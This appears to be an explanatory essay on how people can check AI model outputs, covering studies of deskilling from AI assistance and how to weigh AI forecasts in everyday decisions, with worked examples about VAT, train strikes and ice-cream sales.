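These figures compare sessions from the same month that involved similar kinds of work of similar value. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate level, so a working knowledge of the subject may be enough to get most of the benefit. Experts also handed over more at a time, with each prompt setting off about 12 actions, compared with about five for novices. So someone who delegates heavily may still understand the work.

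The link between expertise and success may be weaker than it looks. Claude judged both from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. A session in which the user spotted a mistake and got it fixed could score well on both. Anthropic also couldn't see whether the code later worked in practice. If regular delegation erodes people's skills, today's experts may not keep their advantage.

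Rosa doesn't need to know much about hotels to make some useful checks. She can phone the hotel to confirm the booking, look in her sent folder to see who received the email, and compare the charge on the charity's card with the price in the agent's summary. None of these checks relies on the agent's account alone. They won't show whether the agent overlooked a better hotel, so she could spend ten minutes searching for one herself, or ask the agent for a shortlist before it books anything.

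## What users can still judge without the model

Rosa could check her hotel booking with a phone call, but many checks require some knowledge of the subject. Suppose Nina does the accounts for a small shop in Britain and asks a model how much value added tax (VAT) a price of £120 includes. At the standard rate of 20 per cent, the answer is £20, because the price before tax was £100. If the model takes 20 per cent of £120 and answers £24, she will probably notice the mistake only if she understands the calculation.

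Whether she understands it depends partly on how she has used the model before. If she has always pasted in prices and copied the answers, she has had little practice. If she has worked out the tax herself and asked the model to explain her mistakes, she is more likely to see that £24 is too much. An error she misses looks to her like another correct answer, so she may trust the model more, hand over more of the accounts and get even less practice.

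People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described parts of this loop. One person checked AI agents' work at first, but said "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty". A third started checking more carefully after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Interviews can't show whether anyone's skills really declined, so researchers have to test people without the model to find out.

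### Asking for the move or thinking aloud

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies that used board games. In one, 139 people completed a Connect Four puzzle with an AI assistant and then a similar one without it. In the other, 111 people completed one Othello puzzle with the assistant and two without it. The researchers excluded skilled players and people who wrote poor prompts. The assistant ran on GPT-5.5, and the researchers gave it the best next move, so its advice was unlikely to be wrong. They instructed it to coach people but to give them the move if they asked.

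Li and colleagues classified the messages people wrote. In some, people asked for a solution, such as "What should I do now?" In others, they thought aloud, for example by explaining that the opponent could block a move they were considering. In Connect Four, people who did well without the assistant had thought aloud in a larger share of their messages. The Othello study measured performance more precisely, by counting each player's discs at the end. The table shows how each behaviour correlated with the scores.

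| Share of messages in which people | Score with the assistant | Later score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Thought aloud | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| Asked for the move | +0.38 | −0.22 |

These links are modest. Thinking aloud accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation in how people ranked without the assistant, and asking for the move about 5 per cent.

People who scored well with the assistant tended to do worse than the others without it. Of the 29 people whom the researchers counted as successful with help, 11 were also successful alone, compared with 45 of the other 68. One player, who opened with "where?!" and then wrote "now?" four times, narrowly won with the assistant, with 33 of the 64 discs, but averaged only 24 without it. Another asked about general principles and lost badly with the assistant, but later tied for the highest unaided score. That player called the assistant unhelpful,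 so neither a good result with the assistant nor a satisfied user is a reliable sign of learning.

Thinking aloud may help because it gives the assistant something to correct. One player wrote that White could not take a corner, and the assistant explained why it could. But people who think aloud may also pay more attention to the board, and they might have done better anyway. Li and colleagues adjusted for each player's first unaided move, confidence in that move and self-rated skill, and thinking aloud was still linked to better performance. These measures barely predicted performance even among 100 people who played without AI, so adjusting for them does little to rule out that explanation.

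The researchers also rewrote real messages to see how the assistant would respond. Direct requests produced more direct answers, and questions about the previous move produced more descriptions of the board. Some thinking aloud also led to direct answers, especially when people named a move and asked whether it was good. A user's wording can change the help they get, but these results don't show that it changes what they learn.

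### Learning a new programming tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied a skill people need to check a model's work. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. They randomly gave half an assistant running on GPT-4o, which could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts.

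The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points (p = 0.01). Anthropic's summary of the study gives averages of 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without, a slightly larger gap. The programmers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

The gap was largest on the questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the programmers without AI learned from making and fixing mistakes. The median programmer ran into three errors without AI and one with it.

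Random assignment makes this good evidence that access to the assistant reduced what people learned in the session. It doesn't show which way of using the assistant was best, because people chose how to use it. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns of use.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
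| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as the programmers without AI, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33 per cent. These groups are too small to establish that asking for explanations protects learning. People who found Trio easy may also have been more likely to ask about concepts, and people who were already struggling may have been more likely to keep asking the assistant to fix their code. Those who kept asking for fixes took the longest and scored the lowest, so spending time with the assistant was not enough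 for learning. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference.

The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the study doesn't show how much either group would have remembered a month later.

### Experiments that change how people use a model

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, illustrate why self-chosen patterns of use can mislead. In their second experiment, people practised fractions with or without GPT-5, then attempted three problems alone. Those who said they had used GPT-5 mainly to get answers solved 65 per cent of the problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints or clarification and 77 per cent for the control group, which practised without it.

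But people who had the assistant and said they didn't use it solved 89 per cent. They had practised in much the same way as the control group, so their 12-point advantage probably came from existing differences between the groups. Such differences could also explain part of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints. All the groups scored similarly on a test beforehand, but it had only three easy problems.

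Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different kinds of help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes one by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Compared with students who had no AI, those with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48 per cent better in practice sessions but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without AI. Those with a version that gave hints instead of solutions did 127 per cent better in practice sessions, with no detectable loss in the exam. The hints version also drew on guidance from teachers, so withholding solutions may not explain the whole difference.

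In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) kept the assistant the same and tried to change how people used it. In August 2026, they asked 704 people to practise fractions and then take a test alone. Most had an assistant that gave guidance by default and full solutions on request. After each practice problem, some of them saw a short message about how they had used the assistant and what this meant for their practice.

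People who received this feedback asked for the complete answer on about 12 per cent of problems, compared with 16 per cent for people who had the assistant but no feedback. They also scored higher on the test, about 66 per cent compared with 60. Offering more points for using less help had no detectable effect on either measure. The feedback also included advice to pay attention to one's own understanding, which might have improved people's scores even if they had asked for just as many complete answers.

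These experiments randomly assigned the help or feedback people received, but people still decided how much thinking to do. Someone can copy a hint without thinking, or study a full solution line by line. Fan notes that none of the studies in that review randomly assigned who did the thinking, so it is plausible but unproven that this is what matters.

### The Stanford review

The wider evidence is mixed. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford updated their review of AI in education in November 2026. Of the 1,686 papers in their collection, 52 met their standard for strong evidence of cause and effect, and 42 of those studied tools for students. The reviewers found that AI was more likely to support learning when students used it to understand material than when they used it to produce work, but neither use helped consistently.

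One of the studies, by Contractor and Reyes, gave 211 American students either AI or traditional resources to learn about a technical topic and write an essay. Those with AI knew more about the topic afterwards, and still did a week later, so access to AI doesn't always reduce learning. Students who used AI mainly to draft their essays wrote better ones with its help, but the improvement disappeared when they wrote another essay alone. However, the students chose how to use AI, so the difference between drafting and asking for explanations may reflect differences between the students themselves, as with Shen and Tamkin's patterns.

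Other results count against a rule that models should always withhold answers. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, 199 American students received feedback from GPT-5 on practice tasks. Those who immediately got the right answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. Another study found no significant benefit from making students attempt a task before they could use AI. An answer may do less harm when it explains a mistake the student has just made than when it replaces their own attempt, but the review doesn't establish this.

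Small classroom studies don't settle the matter. In *Beyond Access* (2026), statistics students who were guided in using a model scored about 14 points higher on the final exam than those with unrestricted use, but the margin of error was wide enough that there may have been no real difference.

Most of these studies tested whether people could do a task alone, not whether they could spot a model's mistakes. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study that came closer, in which people used AI to help verify claims over several weeks. They became more accurate while they had help, but their accuracy before getting help did not detectably improve between sessions, and their accuracy on new claims immediately after using AI fell over the weeks. The study didn't compare ways of using AI, so it can't show which habits would have prevented the decline.

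### Which skills are worth keeping

Some skills may not be worth keeping if a model can reliably replace them. Few people regret that calculators have left them slow at long division, and the time Nina spends practising VAT is time away from customers. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) similarly argues that as AI becomes more reliable, it should matter less if doctors lack the skills of earlier generations. How much it matters depends on how likely the AI is to fail, how long a failure would last, how important and urgent the procedure is, and what alternatives exist.

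This argument is convincing when failures are obvious. If the model is offline for an afternoon, Nina can wait or phone an accountant. But if it gives the tax as £24, the accountant can help only if Nina suspects a mistake, and she needs some skill to suspect one.

A better model can still make up for lost skill if it makes few enough mistakes. Suppose a model gets 20 of every 1,000 calculations wrong and Nina catches 60 per cent of the errors, so eight get through. She then stops practising and catches only 10 per cent. If a new model makes five errors per 1,000 calculations, four or five get through, and her accounts are more accurate than before. If it makes 10, nine get through, and her accounts are slightly less accurate than before.

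Even with the model that makes five errors, only two would get through if she kept her skill. Avoiding two or three mistakes in 1,000 may not justify the practice for a shop, where the mistakes are small, but it probably would for a nurse checking drug doses.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) discusses an economic model in which a firm accepts lower output now so that its workers keep the skills they will need when AI fails. The economic model treats an AI's capability and reliability separately, which matters because a new system might handle harder accounts than the old one without making fewer mistakes on simple ones. The law can also limit the firm's choice, since the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training.

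Another person or program can sometimes do the checking. Nina could use accounting software that applies a fixed VAT formula, and she would then have little reason to practise the sum. But a check covers only what its designer thought of. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes experienced developers who assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests. The code could still have contained an error that nobody had thought to test for.

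Checking often takes a narrower skill than the one the model replaces. Nina can check the tax without preparing all the accounts by hand. She only has to know that adding 20 per cent to the price before tax should give £120. If the tax were £24, the price before tax would be £96, and adding 20 per cent would give £115.20 instead of £120.

The same may be true of programming. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering the exact form of a command will matter less than designing the whole system. They also say that people need to be able to read code and find errors to check what AI has written. But the programmers in their study who worked without AI probably got better at finding errors by writing code and fixing their own mistakes. People may therefore need to keep doing some of the work themselves to stay good at checking it. Nina could work out the tax on a few invoices each month before looking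 at the model's answers, which would give her practice and show her whether she would still notice a mistake.

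## Using a model's forecast in a decision

Nina can check a tax calculation by adding 20 per cent to the price before tax. A forecast is harder to check, because nobody knows the outcome when the user has to decide. Suppose Yusuf, a freelance sound engineer, has a job in another city next Friday that pays £100. He plans to go by train and would lose the fee if there were a strike. A back-up coach ticket costs £20 and would get him there whether or not there is a strike. He asks a model how likely a strike is, and it gives a probability of 22 per cent.

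Yusuf can check some of the facts behind that number, such as whether the union has called a ballot, but he can't look up the chance itself. The model's reasons may not help much either. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that an AI system can reach conclusions that its own reasoning doesn't support. They consider this particularly hard to detect in forecasting, where the outcome is still unknown.

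### When an error changes the decision

If the chance of a strike is 20 per cent, travelling without the coach ticket costs Yusuf £20 on average, the same as the ticket. He should therefore buy the ticket only if the chance is above 20 per cent.

Suppose the true chance is 10 per cent, which is also what Yusuf thought before he asked. If he relies fully on the model, he spends £20 to avoid an expected loss of £10. If he gives the two estimates equal weight, his estimate is 16 per cent and he doesn't buy the ticket. The model would change his decision only if his weight on advice were above 0.83.

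In the forecasting experiments in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, people gave an AI's recommendation an average weight of 0.38. That weight would move Yusuf's estimate only to about 15 per cent. But the average would be the same if 38 per cent of people adopted the model's figure and the rest ignored it, and those 38 per cent would buy a ticket that wasn't worth the price.

The size of a forecasting error is a poor predictor of the harm it does. The table shows what would happen if Yusuf followed each of four forecasts.

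| True chance of a strike | Model's forecast | Yusuf's decision | Average cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | Buys the ticket | £10 |
| 10% | 19% | Doesn't buy it | None |
| 19% | 21% | Buys the ticket | £1 |
| 40% | 18% | Doesn't buy it | £20 |

An error of nine points does no harm if the forecast is still on the same side of 20 per cent as the true chance. Even a two-point error can change the decision if it moves the forecast across 20 per cent, but it does little harm because the true chance is then close to 20 per cent and the two choices are almost equally good. Errors do the most harm when they put the forecast on the wrong side of 20 per cent and the true chance is far from it.

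Moving halfway to the model's forecast can lead to the wrong decision. If the true chance were 30 per cent and Yusuf still started from 10, the model's 22 per cent would be too low but would lead him to the right decision. Moving halfway would put his estimate at 16 per cent and leave him without a ticket, which would cost him £10 on average.

### What one outcome can show

A forecast of 22 per cent means that there will usually be no strike, so if the trains run on Friday, that is only weak evidence that the model was wrong. Suppose Yusuf thought at first that his 10 per cent and the model's 22 per cent were equally likely to be the true chance. A Friday without a strike would lower the probability that the model was right only from 50 to 46 per cent. A strike would not prove it right either, but would raise that probability to 69 per cent.

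He could learn much more from a long record. Of 100 unrelated events that he put at 10% and the model put at 22%, about 10 would happen if he was right and about 22 if the model was.

Researchers usually score such records with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. When the true chance is 10 per cent, forecasts of 10 per cent score 0.090 on average and forecasts of 22 per cent score 0.104. But whenever a strike happens, the 22 per cent forecast scores better (0.61 compared with 0.81), so a short record can easily favour the less accurate forecaster.

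This also makes over-reliance harder to identify. An answer of 1880 to a question about the Suez Canal is wrong, but a forecast of 22 per cent isn't wrong just because the trains run. Guo and colleagues' definition works better here because it doesn't depend on how the event turned out.

### Two experiments with different results

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to a model improves people's forecasts. In November 2023, participants forecast six quantities for the end of December, including the number of commercial flights in operation, the number of migrants and refugees reaching Europe across the Mediterranean, and the dollar-rouble exchange rate. The researchers analysed answers from 991 people.

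Two groups could chat with an assistant that ran on GPT-4 Turbo and had no internet access. The researchers instructed one group's assistant to follow the methods of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. They instructed the other group's assistant to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar events have happened before). A control group had an older, weaker model instructed not to give forecasts.

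People's errors were 24 per cent smaller than the control group's with the superforecasting assistant and 28 per cent smaller with the overconfident one. The overconfident assistant's slight advantage came from one question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, which some people may have confused with the price of a bitcoin. Without that question, errors were 41 per cent smaller with the superforecasting assistant and 29 per cent smaller with the overconfident one. The researchers decided to exclude the question only after seeing the data, so it is uncertain which assistant helped more.

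It is surprising that the overconfident assistant helped at all, because when the researchers put the six questions to it directly, its answers were off by between 13 and 471 per cent. Its worst answer, for the Mediterranean crossings, was nearly six times the true number. Yet people who used it did about as well on that question as the control group. They may have rejected its figure, or their own guesses may have been just as bad. The experiment can't show which, because nobody made a forecast before using the assistant.

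Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) report a less encouraging result in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*. They showed about 300 managers and executives a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and asked each to forecast the price a month later. They then randomly assigned people either to discuss the share in small groups or to consult ChatGPT on their own (Çelebi, 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*). Afterward, everyone made a second forecast.

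People who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, and people who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts proved less accurate than their original ones, while discussion had made forecasts more accurate.

| | Schoenegger and colleagues | Parra-Moyano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 991 people recruited online | About 300 managers and executives |
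| Comparison | A weaker model that gave no forecasts | Discussion with peers, and each person's first forecast |
| Task | Six quantities, over five weeks ahead | One share price, a month ahead |
| Realised outcomes | Six | One |
| Result with the model | Smaller errors | Larger errors |

The comparison groups explain part of the difference. A model could easily be more useful than a weaker model that refuses to forecast, and less useful than a conversation with several experienced colleagues. Schoenegger and colleagues had no group that worked without a model. They acknowledge that their assistants might have made people less accurate than they would have been alone, but think this unlikely. But the comparison groups can't explain the whole difference, because the executives' forecasts after using ChatGPT were also worse than their first ones.

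The task probably matters too. Few people know how many commercial flights operate in a day, so even a rough figure from a model could keep them from guessing wildly. The executives, however, had already seen Nvidia's recent price, which is a good starting point for a forecast one month ahead. Their version of ChatGPT had no live market data, so it could add little beyond an argument about the trend.

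The most important difference is the number of outcomes. All the executives forecast the price of the same share, so the experiment tested only once whether greater optimism was justified. If Nvidia's price had risen sharply that month, the same $5.11 increase in their forecasts would probably have made the ChatGPT users more accurate, and the peer groups' caution would have made them less accurate. Six outcomes are better than one but still few, as the effect of the Bitcoin question shows.

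The executives' experiment is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT made people more optimistic than discussion did, but weak evidence that it generally makes forecasts worse. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) supports the finding about optimism. It found that language models overestimated how much past trends in share prices continue, and that their forecasts of returns were too optimistic. The models also gave ranges that were too narrow.

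The evidence that ChatGPT made the executives overconfident is less convincing. According to Çelebi, the researchers treated forecasts with decimals as a sign of overconfidence, and these became more common among ChatGPT users. But those users may simply have copied figures such as $150.25 from the chat.

### How accurate forecasts are in late 2026

Both experiments used models that are now out of date, and forecasting systems have improved a lot since. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which automated forecasters, or bots, answer the same questions as a team of 10 professional forecasters, without seeing the professionals' answers. The table shows how a team of the best bots scored against the professionals. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

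| Tournament | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The gap in summer 2026 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935), according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Four of the 10 professionals still each beat every bot. The choice of bots also matters, because a team of all 274 scored −12.1.

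ForecastBench, another continuing test, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from databases of figures such as share prices. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

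Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for questions they never saw. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The superforecasters' score on market questions also comes from only 57 resolved questions, according to *The copier line* (2026), an analysis of ForecastBench's data. The Metaculus results point to a similar conclusion without needing that statistical adjustment, because the professionals and the bots answered the same questions at the same time.

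Developers' own papers need more caution. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that papers claiming that models beat superforecasters tested the models on questions whose answers were already known. A model may have learned some of those answers in training or found them while searching for news. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) checked for such leaks and also tested the system, which they built at the investment firm Bridgewater, on live questions. The system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but was slightly less accurate than the market price on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets.

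These results are mostly for specialised systems that search for news, make several forecasts and combine them. Yusuf is more likely to ask an ordinary chatbot. In the spring tournament, Metaculus also entered bots that gave general-purpose models a news summary and a standard prompt. None reached the top 10, and only one reached the top 20. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models are about six months behind the specialised systems and expects them to match top human forecasters by the end of 2026.

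If that is right, someone with no special knowledge of a question would usually do better to follow a good model's forecast than to ignore it. But a model's average accuracy doesn't show whether an error will put its forecast above or below 20 per cent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested three older models on 568 questions and found that they overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 points on average. GPT-4o overestimated it by an average of 12 points, the same as the error in Yusuf's example. The models also tended to make the same errors, so asking another one might not have exposed the problem. Newer models may not share this bias.

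Alur and colleagues report that models also tend to make forecasts that are too close to 50 per cent. An event with a true chance of 85 per cent might get a forecast of 60, and a strike with a 10 per cent chance could get one above 20. Their system corrects for this by moving its final forecasts away from 50 per cent, but a user who applied such a correction to a model that didn't need it would make the forecast worse.

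Alur and colleagues also found that forecasts varied between runs, because the model might miss a key fact or start from the wrong base rate. If Yusuf got 14 per cent in one chat and 26 in another, his decision would depend on which he saw. He could ask the same question in several new chats and average the answers. Alur and colleagues found it hard to improve on this average with more complicated methods. Averaging reduces random variation but not a bias that affects every answer.

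### From a good forecast to a good decision

A more accurate forecast doesn't guarantee a better result. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Fahse and colleagues of bakeries that used AI to forecast the next day's sales. The forecasts became more accurate, and the bakeries threw less away but also sold less.

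One possible explanation is that the two kinds of error have different costs. Suppose a loaf costs £1 to make and sells for £3. An unsold loaf loses the bakery £1, while running out loses it £2 for each customer who leaves without one. The bakery should therefore make more loaves than it expects to sell. If its staff used to do this by guessing high, a more accurate forecast could lead them to bake too few. They would need to treat the forecast as an estimate of demand and decide separately how much extra to bake.

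Many decisions also require a forecast of what will happen if the user acts. Yusuf's coach ticket has no effect on the strike, but a café owner who asks whether sales will fall next month may want to know whether they will fall if she raises her prices. Alexander reports that models did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts told him that models had probably improved since but were still behind top superforecasters.

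Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a rising cost of living tends to make the café owner raise her prices and also makes her customers spend less. A model could then correctly predict lower sales in months when she raises prices, even though the higher prices caused only part of the fall.

Models are also weak at forecasting progress in AI. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year, and it then solved one. The repeated underestimates are much stronger evidence of poor forecasting than this one miss, since events with a 5 per cent chance do sometimes happen.

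### A number, reasons or a chat

A model can give Yusuf its forecast as a bare number, a number with reasons, or part of a conversation. A bare number is easy to compare with 20 per cent, but it gives him no reasoning to check. A word such as "unlikely" is worse, because it could mean either 10 or 22 per cent. If the model instead recommends buying the ticket, he can't see the comparison, and the model can't make it properly without information on what the ticket costs and what he could lose.

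When a forecast comes with reasons, the person using it can check them. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), for example, presents probabilities from experts, a forecasting community and three AI systems, along with the reasons the AI systems gave. If the forecasts differ widely, readers can see that the answer is uncertain and look for the assumption behind the disagreement.

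But reasons can also make a bad forecast more persuasive, as explanations did for wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that the executives likewise gave too much weight to ChatGPT because its answers seemed authoritative. Their experiment didn't vary how much detail people saw, so it didn't test this explanation.

Some reasons are easier to check than others. In the standard prompt for its own bots, Metaculus asks for the time left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome, and adds that the world usually changes slowly. Yusuf could ask for these too, and for the number of recent strike threats that ended in a strike. If the model's answer is two of the last 20, he can look for those cases in the news. Finding them would give him a reason to question a forecast of 22 per cent, though it wouldn't prove that the chance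 this time is 10 per cent.

A chat lets him ask these questions himself and add facts the model doesn't have. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that chatting may have helped their participants by making them think harder about the questions. This is possible, since even the overconfident assistant improved accuracy. But all three groups had a chat, and only the control group's model refused to give forecasts, so the benefit may have come from the forecasts themselves. The control model was also much weaker in general, which could explain some of the difference.

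An experiment could separate these effects by giving everyone the same forecasts and randomly assigning them to see the number alone, the number with reasons, or a chat. People would state their own estimates first and then make decisions with known costs. The forecasts would need to cover many unrelated events and include errors both above and below the point at which people should act. Researchers could then see whether a format helped people reject harmful errors or only changed how far they moved their estimates towards the model's.

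Yusuf can make his decision easier by working out the 20 per cent threshold and writing down his estimate before he asks the model. If the forecast is 3 or 70 per cent, he probably doesn't need to worry about an error of a few points. If it is 22 per cent, a small change in the forecast would change his decision, so he can spend a few minutes checking the news about the strike, or wait a day if the coach still has seats.

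## When a model's forecast adds information

An accurate forecast may be of little use to Yusuf if he already knows the information it is based on. Suppose he reads that talks with the union have collapsed and raises his estimate of the chance of a strike. If the model's forecast of 22 per cent is based on the same report, he would count the report twice by raising his estimate again.

A model's forecast helps most when its errors differ from the user's. Suppose Hana, who runs an ice-cream stall, expects to sell 400 ice creams on Saturday and sells 500. One model forecast 420 and another forecast 580, so each was wrong by 80. Averaging her forecast with the first model's gives 410, which is 90 too low. Averaging it with the second model's gives 490, which is only 10 too low, because that model's overestimate offsets most of her underestimate.

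| Hana's forecast | Model's forecast | Average | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 420 | 410 | 90 |
| 400 | 580 | 490 | 10 |

The models were equally accurate, but the one that forecast 420 was too low, as Hana was, so averaging its forecast with hers hardly helped. According to *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026), the squared error of an average exactly equals the average squared error of the forecasts minus their average squared distance from the average. Hana's forecast and the model's have an average squared error of 8,200 in both rows, but the distance term subtracts only 100 in the top row and 8,100 in the bottom one. A wild guess would also be far from her forecast, but it would usually raise the average squared error by more than the distance term subtracts.

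### People and AI together

Gor and colleagues' quiz teams did better than either the players or the AIs alone, but most experiments haven't found this. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with AI that predated chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. The table shows the average differences in performance, in standard deviations.

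| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually did better with AI's help, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. This is a demanding comparison, because users often don't know in advance which is better. The −0.35 also comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis, because few experiments tested the AI alone.

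In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In an experiment they cite, people classified 81 per cent of bird pictures correctly, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent.

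The best forecasting systems are now about as good as top human forecasters, so most people who consult one on a general question are probably in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews. Hana may be in a better position when the question is about her own stall, because she knows things about it that no model does.

People may also need practice to learn when a model is wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants were shown the right answers as they went along. When participants saw the AI's explanations but not the right answers, the human–AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). When they saw both, the combination did slightly better (+0.30), although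 the margin of error included zero. No experiment varied the feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. Such feedback is especially hard for forecasters to get, because they may wait months for an outcome.

### A rule for someone unsure of the model

Hana may have no idea how good a model is at forecasting ice-cream sales. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when someone like her can use a model's forecasts and be certain of doing better, on average, than she would alone. This requires less than complementarity, because she doesn't also have to outperform the model.

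They assume that she knows how accurate her own forecasts are and how closely the model's resemble them. She can easily check the resemblance by asking the model for forecasts for many Saturdays and comparing them with hers. She doesn't know how closely the model's forecasts follow actual sales, because she has to wait for each Saturday to find out. She wants a fixed rule for combining the two forecasts that reduces her average squared error at every level of model accuracy she thinks possible.

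If her errors and the model's are unrelated, or tend to go in opposite directions, such a rule exists for any model that she can count on to be at least slightly informative. If they tend to err in the same direction, the model has to be more informative, or her own forecasts less accurate, to make up for it. The exact condition is:

γ < δ × Var(H|θ) / Var(H)

- θ is the outcome, here how far Saturday's sales are above or below average.
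- H is Hana's forecast of θ, scaled so that her forecasts are neither too extreme nor too cautious on average.
- Var(H) is the variance of her forecasts, or how much they differ from one Saturday to another.
- Var(H|θ) is the variance that remains among Saturdays with the same sales, which is the noise in her forecasts.
- δ is the smallest covariance she thinks possible between the model's forecasts and actual sales. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together.
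- γ is the largest covariance she thinks possible between her errors and the model's.

Suppose that Var(θ) is 1, Var(H) is 0.5, Var(H|θ) is 0.25, δ is 0.4, and the variance of the model's forecasts is 1. The threshold for γ is then 0.4 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.2. Hana's mean squared error when she works alone is 0.5. If she adds a fixed share of the model's forecast to her own, the largest reduction in that error she can guarantee is (0.2 − γ)² divided by the variance of the model's forecasts.

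| γ | Correlation between errors | Share of the model's forecast to add | Guaranteed cut in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0 | None |

The guarantee shrinks quickly. Even a modest correlation of 0.22 reduces it from 8 per cent of her original error to 2 per cent.

More simply, the condition is that the model's forecasts are certain to have a higher covariance with sales than with Hana's forecasts. In the three rows of the table, their covariance with her forecasts is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and their covariance with sales is at least 0.4. The last row fails the condition because both covariances could be 0.4.

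She has no safe rule for using the model's forecasts because she is uncertain about the model. Suppose the covariance of the model's forecasts with hers is 0.5, and their covariance with sales could be anything from 0.4 to 0.7. If she knew the covariance with sales was 0.7, she could add a fifth of the model's forecast to hers and cut her error by 0.04. If she knew it was 0.4, she could subtract a tenth of the model's forecast and cut her error by 0.01. Since she doesn't know which it is, adding or subtracting could make her forecasts worse.

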